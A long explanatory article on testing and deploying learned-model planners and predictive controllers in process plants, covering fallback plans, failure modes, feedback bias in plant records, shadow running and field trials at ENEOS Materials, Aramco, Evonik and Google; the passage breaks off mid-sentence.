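Suppose the heater's outlet is at 11 degrees when the plant switches to a product that must stay below 8. With the heater off, the outlet falls to 8.8 degrees after one step and 7.04 after two. No plan can meet the new limit at the first step, so a planner with only hard constraints returns no plan during the switch, when the operator needs one.

Industrial MPC usually avoids this by making only some limits hard. Limits on valve positions stay hard, since a valve cannot open beyond 100 per cent. Engineers rank the limits on process measurements and let the controller relax the less important ones first. On a column, the pressure limit might rank above the limit that prevents flooding, followed by product purity and then energy use. One method minimises the violation of the highest-ranked limit, then holds it at that minimum while doing the same for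 each lower rank in turn. The controller then cannot exceed the pressure limit further to save steam, which it might do for a large enough saving if it minimised a single weighted sum.

A filter needs a similar fallback. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even a small departure from the design assumptions can leave a filter without an acceptable plan. Their method first calculates the smallest limit violations that any plan could achieve, then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that keeps violations to that minimum. Relaxing the limits in this way always gives an answer, but on its own it may never return the plant to the region where the original filter works. They therefore tighten the limits more at later steps and add a barrier function at the end of the plan. They prove that the plant then returns, provided it follows the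 model during the recovery. They tested the method in simulation on a linear system with two state variables and on a vehicle.

If software that controls the process directly can't find an acceptable plan, even if only because the optimiser ran out of time, it should switch to a backup action it has already checked. An advisory planner should show the operator that no acceptable plan exists, which limit is the problem and by how much the best available action would exceed it. If it displayed that action like any other proposal, the operator could easily mistake it for one that stays within limits.

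### Four failures outside the assumptions

A failed sensor can defeat the filter because the filter starts its forecast from the measured state. Suppose the heater's gain is 0.5 and the thermometer sticks at 5 degrees after the first step. The planner keeps selecting full heat. Even with a gain of 0.7, the filter predicts only 11 degrees, so it allows every move. The outlet actually reaches 9 degrees and then 12.2, which breaks the limit. The fault can be detected before then. With gains from 0.5 to 0.7, full heat from 5 degrees should give a reading between 9 and 11, so an unchanged reading of 5 falls outside the model's error bound. A slow drift is harder to detect because each reading can stay within the expected range.

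The backup plan for the reactor assumes a cooling rate of up to 2. If the cooling valve sticks half open, the rate is at most 1 and the safe set shrinks from 10 degrees to 5. A reactor at 10 degrees then rises to 11 degrees and then to 12.2, whatever the filter does. Designers can include the fault in the assumptions and never let the reactor exceed 5 degrees, but this would halve the operating range. They can also base the backup on separate equipment, such as a valve that stops the feed. Interlocks also use separate equipment, so a filter that shares its sensors and valves with the planner cannot replace them.

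Suppose an unmodelled side reaction begins above 9 degrees and raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.5. At 10 degrees, inside the supposed safe set, full cooling now leads to 13 degrees in one step. Calibration runs below 9 degrees would not have revealed the reaction. Wabersich and Zeilinger propose keeping plans where the model is well supported and choosing a terminal set from expert knowledge or around known stable operating points. This helps if the reaction depends on temperature. If a contaminated feed starts it at a familiar temperature, the bound is wrong even though the plan looks well supported.

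**An error bound from too little data.** Suppose a few tests suggested gains from 0.5 to 0.7 when the true gain is 0.8. The outlet reaches 8 degrees after the first move. The planner then selects a move of 7.2, which passes the check because the maximum allowed is 8, and the outlet reaches 12.16 degrees. Conformal methods account for the number of tests, but their guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 tests, there is a 13.5 per cent chance ($0.9^{19}$) that all the errors fall below the true 90th percentile, in which case the nominal 95 per cent bound covers fewer than 90 per cent of cases.

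The reading of 8 degrees was a warning, because the assumed gains allow at most 7. A planner that compares each reading with its bound could have stopped before the second move. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) adds another defence by using two models. The learned model chooses the actions, and a simpler model with stated error bounds checks them. A bad learned model then costs money, but safety depends only on the simpler model's bounds, which engineers can make wide. If they allow gains of up to 0.9, the second move after a reading of 8 can be at most 6.2, and the outlet reaches 11.4 degrees. On a heater whose gain is still 0.5, the same precaution means that the outlet reaches 8.4 degrees after two steps instead of 9.

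## Tests on recorded plant data and shadow running

The error bounds behind a mathematical guarantee have to come from data, and the easiest data to get are the records a plant already has. Engineers can run two kinds of test without putting the plant at risk. In the first, they give the model the early part of an old record and compare its forecasts with the later measurements. In the second, called shadow running, they run the whole planner on live data while nobody acts on its output.

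| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | The model has not learned the basic dynamics | Errors that grow over a plan |
| Error over the planning horizon | Forecasts drift when the model runs on its own predictions | Wrong effects of actions nobody took |
| Error by operating regime | Forecasts are poor in rare conditions | Conditions absent from the record |
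| Response check | An action has the wrong sign, size or delay | Interactions nobody thought to check |
| Shadow running | Live data are faulty, or proposals are late or erratic | What the plant would do if someone followed the proposal |

### Scoring forecasts on held-out data

Held-out data, the records engineers keep out of training, should come from a later period than the training data. On a slow unit, readings from neighbouring minutes are almost identical, so a random split fills the test with near-copies of training samples. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes less obvious problems. A laboratory result may arrive hours or days after someone took the sample, and engineers must compare it with the prediction for the sampling time. If the laboratory updates a value weekly, an hourly query returns 168 copies of each measurement.

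One-step errors look small on a slow process. If a tray temperature typically moves by 0.1 °C a minute, a one-minute forecast of no change is wrong by only 0.1 °C, and a network with the same error has learned nothing useful. Over 30 minutes of steady drift, the no-change forecast would be wrong by 3 °C, so longer forecasts separate good models from bad ones more clearly. They also help engineers choose how far ahead to plan. In simulated linear systems, *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that planning further ahead could worsen control when the predictions were only moderately accurate.

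An average over the whole record can hide large errors in one operating regime. Suppose the error is 0.2 °C during steady running, which makes up 97 per cent of the record, and 3 °C during product changes. The average is still below 0.3 °C, although a planner may be most useful during those changes. Engineers can sort the errors by feed, production rate and loop mode, which plants usually record. They can also check the errors in the region where the optimiser tends to place its solutions. *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026) does this for a simulated refinery column and a gas turbine, labelling each computed optimum by how well the model performs nearby.

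### Why accurate forecasts can lead to bad plans

A held-out test checks the model's predictions only for actions that operators took, so it does not test the predictions a planner needs for other actions.

*Very Exciting* (2026) measured how much the forecast errors of building-heating models rose when MPC chose the actions. A recurrent network trained on ordinary operation had a mean error of 0.08 K on more data of the same kind, but its error was 1.07 K higher under MPC. A linear model had a mean error of 0.10 K on ordinary data, and its error rose by only 0.56 K. The error of a simple network trained on deliberate ramps in the heating rose by 0.016 K. Choosing between the first two models by their errors on ordinary data would therefore have favoured the one that forecast worse under MPC.

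A learned model is trained to minimise prediction error, but in use what matters is the result of the actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this problem objective mismatch, and *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set it out. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions. Control can even get worse as prediction improves, as happened with longer training in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), which used a simulated population of neurons and measured one-step prediction error. The proposed explanation was that the strength of the input's effect had shifted and the network's predicted response had not changed to match. A simple linear model that kept re-estimating this strength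 controlled better.

The vinyl acetate experiments of Dake and colleagues show the same problem in a chemical process, even though the training data covered exactly the range in which the optimiser could search. The grey-box models' validation errors were about 2 per cent of the mean concentration or less. But of the six types of model they trained, only one reliably recovered the plant's optimum, and it had learned from direct measurements of the reaction rates, which a real plant would not have. The others could get the rates wrong and still reproduce the recorded concentrations. A conventional rate equation of the correct form needed far less data. It lost only 1.28 per cent of the profit when fitted to about 0.25 per cent of the record with 1 per cent measurement noise.

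### How existing control hides the effect of an action

The heater shows how a model can fit every record and still have an effect backwards. Let $T$ and $u$ now be deviations from normal operation, and let $w$ be a random disturbance, such as a change in the inlet temperature:

$$T_{k+1} = 0.8\,T_k + 0.5\,u_k + w_k$$

Suppose operators always set $u = -1.6\,T$, turning the heat down when the outlet is hot and up when it is cold. Then $0.8T + 0.5u = 0.8T - 0.8T = 0$, so each recorded temperature is the latest disturbance. A model with coefficients of −0.8 and −0.5 also predicts $-0.8T - 0.5u = -0.8T + 0.8T = 0$. The two models make identical one-step forecasts throughout the record, but the second predicts that more heat cools the outlet.

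A longer record would not help, because every pair of coefficients $a$ and $b$ with $a = 1.6b$ fits equally well. Forecasting further ahead does not help either. If engineers feed the recorded actions into a two-step forecast, the true model's error is $w_1 + 0.8\,w_0$ and the reversed model's is $w_1 - 0.8\,w_0$, which are the same size on average. A model in which the heater does nothing has an error of only $w_1$, so it scores better than the true model. This happens because the second recorded action was a response to $w_0$, which the forecast did not include. Training on whole trajectories from such a record would favour the model in which the heater has no effect.

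The reversed model does no harm while the target stays at its normal value, since the best action under either model is $-1.6T$. If the outlet is at 0 and operators ask for 1 degree more, the correct action is +2, but the planner with the reversed model chooses −2 and the outlet falls to −1. The planner then replans and chooses −0.4, which leaves the outlet at −1. Every later replan gives the same result.

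Siang and colleagues retell an example from the control engineer John MacGregor about a distillation column. More reflux makes the top product purer, but the records showed the opposite, because operators and the controller added reflux whenever purity fell. Real control is rarely as exact as in the heater example, so plant records usually contain some information about true effects. Even so, *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that fitting a model directly to data recorded under feedback can fail to identify the true plant however long the record is, because the disturbance affects both the measurement and, through the controller, the action.

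### Checking each response

Engineers can look for a reversed effect without touching the plant. They start the model from a recorded state, raise one action slightly, hold it, and compare the forecast with one where no action changes. They repeat this from many states and for every action, then compare the sign, delay and final size of each response with what they know about the process. For the heater, the true model predicts an eventual rise of $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$ °C per unit of setting, while the reversed model predicts a fall of 0.28 °C. Engineers can check the size independently with an energy balance. For units that already have MPC, Siang and colleagues suggest using the MPC models, if they are reasonably accurate, to estimate how long a response takes.

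The size of a predicted effect matters as much as its sign. Coefficients of 0.16 and 0.1 also fit the heater's record and have the right signs, but they predict a rise of only 0.12 °C per unit, about a twentieth of the true effect. A planner using this model could call for far too much heat when the target changes. The correct sign can also differ between operating regimes. For example, more reflux can make the separation worse on a column close to flooding, so engineers should repeat the check in each regime.

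### Tests, varied operation and physical constraints

The most direct remedy is a plant test. If operators set $u = -1.6T + r$, where $r$ is a random test move, the next temperature is $0.5r + w$, while the reversed model predicts $-0.5r$. With disturbances of about 1 degree and test moves of ±1, a record of 100 steps determines the coefficient to within about 0.1. With moves of ±0.1, the same precision takes 10,000 steps. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) derives this trade-off for linear systems, showing that an injected signal removes the bias from feedback but a weak signal needs more samples. The remedy is less complete for nonlinear plants. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits the response of the whole loop to an outside signal, which reduces the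 bias without eliminating it.

Test moves disturb production, so it is worth first searching the record for periods when the plant was controlled differently. Suppose a second shift sets $u = -T$ instead of $-1.6T$. The next temperature in that shift's record averages $0.3T$, so $a - b = 0.3$. The first shift's record gives $a - 1.6b = 0$, and solving the two equations gives the true values, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015) uses the same principle by deliberately switching between controllers. Periods with a loop in manual can also help, provided operators did not choose the manual moves in response to the same disturbances.

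Physical constraints rule out some wrong models. Requiring $b > 0$ removes the reversed heater model but not the one with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.1. If engineers also know from a cooling test that $a = 0.8$, only $b = 0.5$ fits. In *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026), three methods built on simple heat-flow equations led to low heating use and little discomfort in most buildings. Control with an unconstrained network used more heat and still left many buildings uncomfortable. Dake and colleagues propose testing whether it helps their grey-box models to fix the direction in which a reaction rate responds to an input such as temperature.

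Field results do not yet isolate the benefit of adding physical constraints to learned models. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists two heating trials in Dübendorf, Switzerland, whose controllers learned on different simulators. The controller trained on an ordinary recurrent network cut energy use by 27 per cent over 5 days, and the one trained on a physically consistent network cut it by 26 to 32 per cent over 30 days. The heating systems also differed, so the similar savings are weak evidence of the constraint's effect.

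### Running the planner in the shadows

During shadow running, the planner reads live measurements and proposes actions at its normal interval while operators run the plant as before. Engineers should store two forecasts each time, one for the proposed actions and one for the actions the operators then took. They have to compute the second forecast afterwards, once those actions are known, and it is the only one they can score against later measurements.

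Live data contain faults that engineers may have removed from the training record, such as a plugged pressure tap or two computers whose clocks are out of sync. Shadow running also shows how often the optimiser runs out of time, finds no acceptable plan, or changes its proposal sharply from one minute to the next. A month without a product change or a sensor failure does not test how the planner handles either, so engineers should decide beforehand which events the run has to include.

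Agreement with operators is weak evidence, because the reversed heater model would match their logged moves exactly until someone changed the target. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since the planner may have found a better move or may be exploiting an error in its model. The most useful cases are those in which an operator happened to make roughly the proposed move, because the result is then on record.

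Engineers can also search old records for such cases. *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* (2025) compared optimised settings for a gas-fired power plant with its actual operation at 950 and 1,090 MW, and estimated an average efficiency gain of 0.76 percentage points. Such a comparison is fair only if the conditions match. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, for example, so the effect of weather can be mistaken for the effect of a setting.

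Comparing a forecast with a measurement can also exaggerate the benefit. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) ran MPC in what it calls advisor mode on 16 test batches from a process that conditions material with water and steam. It compared the recorded batches with MPC's predicted trajectories on the process capability index, which measures how comfortably a quality stays within its specification. The predictions looked significantly better on all three qualities. But a forecast leaves out disturbances that the model cannot predict, so it varies less than the measurements do. A quality centred between limits of ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an index of 0.67. A model that captures half of the variance would give a forecast with an index of 0.94, with no change in the control. Comparing two forecasts, one with the recorded actions and one with the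 proposed actions, would avoid this error but would not prevent model exploitation.

### A world model of a grinding mill

In machine learning, a world model is a network that compresses observations into a small internal state and predicts how actions will change that state. *Digital Twin of a SAG Mill*, by Martinez Ordonez, Campos and Munoz Veron, applies the idea to a semi-autogenous grinding (SAG) mill at the mining company Minera Chinalco Perú. A SAG mill is a large rotating drum in which lumps of ore, usually with some steel balls, break one another up. The paper was on the programme of the June 2026 World Mining Congress in Lima, which included several sessions on digital twins of processing plants, mills and tailings facilities, according to the congress's *Technical Program Introduction* (2026).

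The first network compresses 195 numbers, covering 15 minutes of 13 measurements, into 8. The second, a recurrent network, predicts the future state from a sequence of these compressed states, the operators' setpoints and measured disturbances. It outputs a mixture of eight bell curves instead of a single value. The software draws 200 to 1,000 samples from the mixture, converts them back into measurements and displays the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The system has no optimiser, so operators must think of the alternatives to compare.

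Martinez Ordonez and colleagues split one-minute data by date and tested the model on data from January 2026, when the type of ore changed several times. The average error for predictions 30 minutes ahead was 5 per cent or less for eight of the 13 variables, including throughput, power and pressure. It was above 10 per cent for four, including impact intensity and pebble tonnage. According to the paper, operators must keep impacts and pebble load within limits while maximising throughput, so a planner built on this model would poorly predict some of the variables it has to keep within limits.

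The reported errors are for smoothed signals, which are easier to predict than raw ones, and they would be easier to interpret alongside the errors of a forecast that assumes no change. Checking the uncertainty bands would also require a count of how many readings fall outside them. A correct band from the 10th to the 90th percentile should miss one reading in five, but the paper shows a three-hour excerpt and describes the measurements as largely inside the bands.

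The paper also forecasts the effect of a common manual adjustment: 2 per cent less solids, 2 per cent more water, 5 per cent less mill speed and a throughput setpoint 3 per cent higher. The predicted gain was 46 tonnes an hour, with a band from 19 to 73, and the predicted discharge pressure fell by 83 kPa. Both figures come from comparing one forecast with another. Part of the gain may come from the feed controller following its higher setpoint, and because all four settings change together, the effect of each is unknown. The model also received the future course of the disturbances, which an operator would not have. Because the mill runs under an expert system (a set of control rules), its records may have the feedback bias too.

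A production dashboard displayed the forecasts live on 12 February 2026 while the ore type changed, and throughput followed the main predicted trend. Like shadow running, this tested the forecasts under the existing control, but it did not test a recommendation. Martinez Ordonez and colleagues describe the work as a stage before deployment and leave automatic control for later. A useful next test would be to make the four changes one at a time during steady ore conditions and compare each result with its forecast.

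The benefits reported for the mill, the power plant and the conditioning process were all calculated rather than measured, so these studies cannot show whether a smaller error over the planning horizon leads to better plant performance.

### Drift and retraining

A model that passes every test can become wrong later as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul. Recalibrating a sensor shifts its readings suddenly, even though the process has not changed. Engineers should then correct the model's offset and leave its dynamics unchanged. According to Siang and colleagues, a 2010 survey of Japanese industry found that maintenance, not accuracy, was the most pressing problem with soft sensors. They add that plant staff would typically prefer a slightly less accurate model that lasts to a more accurate one that needs frequent repair.

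The usual monitor compares recent forecast errors with those on the held-out data. Quintanilla, Fernández and colleagues trained a model of another SAG mill on 68 hours of data to forecast 2.5 minutes ahead (*Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for real-time optimization*, 2024). In a later version, they retrain the model only when a statistical test finds a deviation from expected behaviour (*Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for an expert-controlled SAG mill*, 2025). This avoids needless retraining, but the test does not show whether the mill is worn or a sensor is faulty, so someone has to investigate.

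The monitor may raise no alarm simply because nobody has moved the input. If a new heating element raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.7, the forecast error is $0.2u$. Near normal operation $u$ is close to zero, so the error is too small to notice. It becomes noticeable only after a large move, such as 5 units, which makes the forecast wrong by one degree. Small scheduled test moves would reveal the change earlier.

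A retrained model is a new model, so engineers should repeat the response checks and shadow running before it replaces the old one. They should also keep the previous version in case they need to return to it.

When operators follow a good planner, its model becomes harder to retrain. On the original heater, the ideal plan is $-1.6T$, the same rule the operators followed in the uninformative record. If they applied the planner's proposals exactly for a year, the newest data would fit the reversed model as well as the true one. Engineers who retrained only on that data could replace a good model with a bad one without seeing the forecast error rise, so they need to keep the original plant tests in the training set.

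## Trials and routine use on working plants

Trials on a working plant show how the real process responds when people or software act on a computed proposal, which simulators and old records cannot show. The main published cases are ENEOS Materials' butadiene column in Japan, Aramco's gas plant in Saudi Arabia, a distillation process at the German company Evonik, and several cooling systems that Google's researchers worked on. The ENEOS Materials and Aramco systems use trained policies, which turn measurements into an action without searching. Evonik's software and most of Google's search a learned model for a single good action or operating point. Only one case, a short trial in a Google data centre, tested a planner in the full sense, using a learned dynamics model to plan and replan a sequence of moves.

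### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. The column runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for MPC and related methods. Operators were still adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

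Yokogawa, which makes control systems, proposed trying reinforcement learning. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project, which began in August 2020, when JSR Corporation owned the plant. Yokogawa had developed the algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

Engineers first built a simulator of the column and trained a policy on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then used past data to check whether the control was stable and how the policy responded to problems. They used live data to check whether the product was within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they returned to training.

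For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. At four recommendations an hour, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. A log of how many recommendations they rejected, and why, would be valuable evidence about both the policy and the operators' review, but Control Global reports only that the period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

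From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself for 35 days, or 840 hours. According to Control Global, operators never took over manually and the plant made no off-specification product. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop it at any time and return to ordinary DCS operation.

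During those 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over manually, so none of the calls can have led to a stop. The operators had the means to intervene, but some wanted permission first. Human-factors research helps to explain this hesitation, which could delay the response to an emergency by minutes.

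No automatic controller had managed this column's two valves before the policy did, so stopping the policy means an operator has to set them by hand again. After years of routine use, some operators may have had little practice at this.

Direct control of the valves was less risky here than it would be on most loops, because it did not replace a PID controller. Operators had been positioning these valves themselves, and adjustments every 15 minutes had been fast enough. ENEOS Materials chose the column for this reason. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, so the case provides little evidence of how a policy would perform in their place.

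### The 40 per cent figure

After a maintenance shutdown, the field test continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the system, and reported 40 per cent lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The reduction therefore applies to only part of the plant's steam use, and perhaps only part of the column's. If the baseline were half of the column's steam use, the column's total would fall by only 20 per cent.

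The announcement includes no dates for the period of manual control and no mention of a correction for feed or weather. The maintenance shutdown may also have contributed to the saving. If the crew cleaned a heat exchanger, the plant could recover more waste heat, and part of the saving would have appeared under manual control too. A saving of 40 per cent is too large to attribute to such effects without evidence, but the published comparison cannot separate them from the effect of the policy.

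Yokogawa's accounts also differ on which version of the control model ran that year. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the same model could stay in use after workers modified the plant during the shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. According to the Yokogawa customer story that includes the interview with plant staff, a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. If so, the year's results show that engineers can update such a policy successfully, but they are weaker evidence that one policy can keep working when the plant changes.

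Sakura told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. The system keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and staff would like to narrow the band to 2 per cent. Long use is good evidence that the plant's staff find the policy worth keeping, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The worked safety case calculates how little 840 hours can prove about such failures.

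### Several policies at a Saudi gas plant

Aramco and Yokogawa have applied the same algorithm to a larger task in the acid gas removal unit at the Fadhili gas plant. In such a unit, an amine solution typically absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and heating it with steam drives them off so that the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but leaves less margin if the level of toxic hydrogen sulphide in the feed suddenly rises.

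According to *AI agency* in Engineer Live, engineers trained several AI agents on a detailed simulator and tested them against a range of disturbances. They then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time, connecting them to the existing DCS and leaving the interlocks intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. Operators reported steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions.

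Engineer Live does not give the length of the trial or the baseline for these savings. It describes the algorithm as working "without predefined models", but the agents learned on a simulator and could have learned its errors.

### Advice to operators at Evonik

Evonik Oxeno, Evonik's business in chemicals with four carbon atoms, built its COMPAS software to advise operators. One application is the distillation of 1-butene, which is hard to separate because other molecules in the feed have similar properties. Operators of such plants usually keep the product purer than required as a safety margin, which uses extra energy. The best settings change with the composition of the feed, and a conventional simulation is too slow to find them during operation.

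The COMPAS team did that computation in advance. According to Evonik, engineers first built a physical simulation using measured material properties and checked it against operating data. They then ran more than a million operating scenarios and trained networks on the results. The networks use current measurements to produce a recommendation within seconds, and a dashboard shows it to the operators, who decide whether to use it. These grey-box models cover conditions that are rare or absent in the plant's historical records. However, any error in the simulation carries over to the models, and running more scenarios does not correct it.

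COMPAS appears to recommend operating points rather than timed sequences of moves. That would make it closer to a fast version of the steady-state optimiser above MPC than to a planner that handles transitions. Its models are in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium.

Evonik researchers published the method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the paper reports that the 1-butene dashboard was associated with an average reduction of 6 per cent in daily steam consumption after its introduction in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This before-and-after comparison does not establish that the dashboard caused the reduction, partly because daily steam use also depends on production. If a plant made 6 per cent less butene, its daily steam use would fall by roughly as much without any improvement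 in operation.

Evonik instead reports a fall of about 6 per cent in specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. That would remove most of the effect of production volume, although a column often needs more steam per tonne at part load. This figure agrees with the earlier one only if production stayed about the same. The company also reports a fall of more than 8.8 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions. Emissions from steam alone should fall by the same percentage as the steam, so either another change contributed or the steam and emissions figures cover different applications. The team forecasts potential long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

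To attribute the saving to the recommendations, an evaluator would need to know how often operators followed them and whether steam use fell more on the days when they did. Evonik is developing a way to send the recommendations to the control system automatically. This would make their effect easier to measure, but operators would no longer check them first.

Another part of the company began an advisory pilot in Singapore in April 2026 with the software firm Imubit. Evonik and Imubit (2026) describe nonlinear models, fitted to plant data, that operators and engineers can use to compare "what-if" scenarios. The main interest is catalyst life, because running the plant harder brings gains today but may shorten the catalyst's useful life months later. The announcement contains no results. The partners plan to agree on baselines and measurement methods during the pilot and to decide on further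 use only after reviewing the outcome, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google and its AI company DeepMind also began with advice. In 2016 they introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent.

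*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why the company moved to direct control. Operators said they had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without operators having to carry out the changes. Other plants that adopt an advisory planner should expect similar pressure to remove the operator's step, which would undermine a safety case that relies on the operator's approval.

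In direct control, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the software discards low-confidence actions and chooses the best one that meets its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes smoothly to the site's ordinary rules, and operators can make the same switch at any time. Unlike the column at Yokkaichi, the data centres have an automatic controller to return to.

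Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. They measured efficiency as the energy needed per unit of cooling, which adjusts for the amount of cooling but not for the weather. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average beginning in September 2017, so the first averages would have included no winter under AI control. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water. Unless the baseline covered the same seasons, some of the improvement that Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data may have come from colder weather.

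The figures of 40 and 30 per cent may rest on different measures and baselines, so they do not show that advice saves more than direct control. Gamble and Gao say that when they removed the human check, they gave the direct controller a narrower operating range for safety and accepted lower savings as a result.

Researchers disagree about what to call this system. *Safety-first AI* describes software that makes predictions and chooses among actions, which could be predictive control, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning. Either way, the software searches a learned model for the action with the best prediction, so model exploitation is possible.

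### A planner trained on three hours of data

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the clearest field test of a planner. On a server floor, the planner controlled dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a cold-water valve, and optimised them together. Previously, a separate PID controller had run each unit, and some units could end up doing little work while others ran at full capacity.

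It used a linear model with time steps of 30 seconds:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

Here $x$ contains air temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan speeds and valve openings, and $d$ the disturbances (the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water). The team greatly reduced the number of coefficients to learn by setting most entries in the matrices to zero, since distant units hardly affect a sensor, and by using the same coefficients for every part of the floor with the same layout.

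To collect training data, the software changed every fan and valve at random for three hours, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and with a limit on each change. The planner then optimised about 1,200 future settings by gradient search, applied the first step and replanned 30 seconds later.

Lazic and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of random moves. They ran the planner with each model for about a day and compared costs over periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. The average cost was 110.2 with the model trained on random moves and 117.9 with the one trained on PID records. The PID controllers had kept the outgoing air at a fixed offset from the incoming water temperature, so a model could learn that relationship instead of the effect of the valves.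 A third model, trained on three hours of moves that an earlier version of the planner had chosen as best, did worst, at 140.4. These results support the argument for plant tests, although with only one day per model the differences could be due to chance.

The team then ran the planner for a day with the same type of setpoints as the PID controllers and compared it with a week of PID control. The value of the objective that the planner minimised was 18 per cent lower, but the cost in money was only 6 per cent lower, because the objective used squared terms that did not match the real prices of power and water. The often quoted saving of about 9 per cent comes from a version that controlled the air temperature near the servers directly, which the PID controllers did not do.

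Although the PID controllers cost more on average, they were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers lightly loaded, at 95.3 against 106.4. The comparison left out about a quarter of each controller's data, from periods when conditions were further from target, so it cannot show which one handled large deviations better. Lazic and colleagues say that longer experiments are needed to measure the savings precisely.

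### Alternating days in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project, which has the best comparison of all these cases. The team controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its members came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, the company that supplied the buildings' control systems.

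Their software has neither a dynamics model nor a policy network. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power and its highest or lowest value of each limited measurement over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings and usually selects

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\;\bigl(\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a) \le c_{\max}$$

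where $\mu_E$ is the average energy prediction, $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement between the networks, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same for a measurement with the upper limit $c_{\max}$. In 5 per cent of cases it instead tries a promising action about which the networks disagree, to gain information. If the spread matched the true error and the error followed a bell curve, an action right at the tightened limit would still break the real one about 16 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for comfort in a building, but not for the pressure in a reactor.

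At first the model's predictions did not depend on the actions. Under the building's ordinary rules, the actions had been nearly the same every day, so the networks could predict energy use well from the measurements alone. Luo and colleagues found the fault with response checks similar to those in the previous section, such as changing a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model and comparing the predicted energy use with what engineers expected. They then removed misleading inputs and accepted a higher prediction error to get more accurate responses. They came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by its score on these checks. Eventually they trained only on data collected while the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the ordinary rules.

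For the comparison, the AI and the ordinary rules took turns controlling each plant, one day at a time, for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, a controller that had Monday one week had Tuesday and not Monday the next, so both got every weekday. The team discarded two hours after each handover, sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared like with like:

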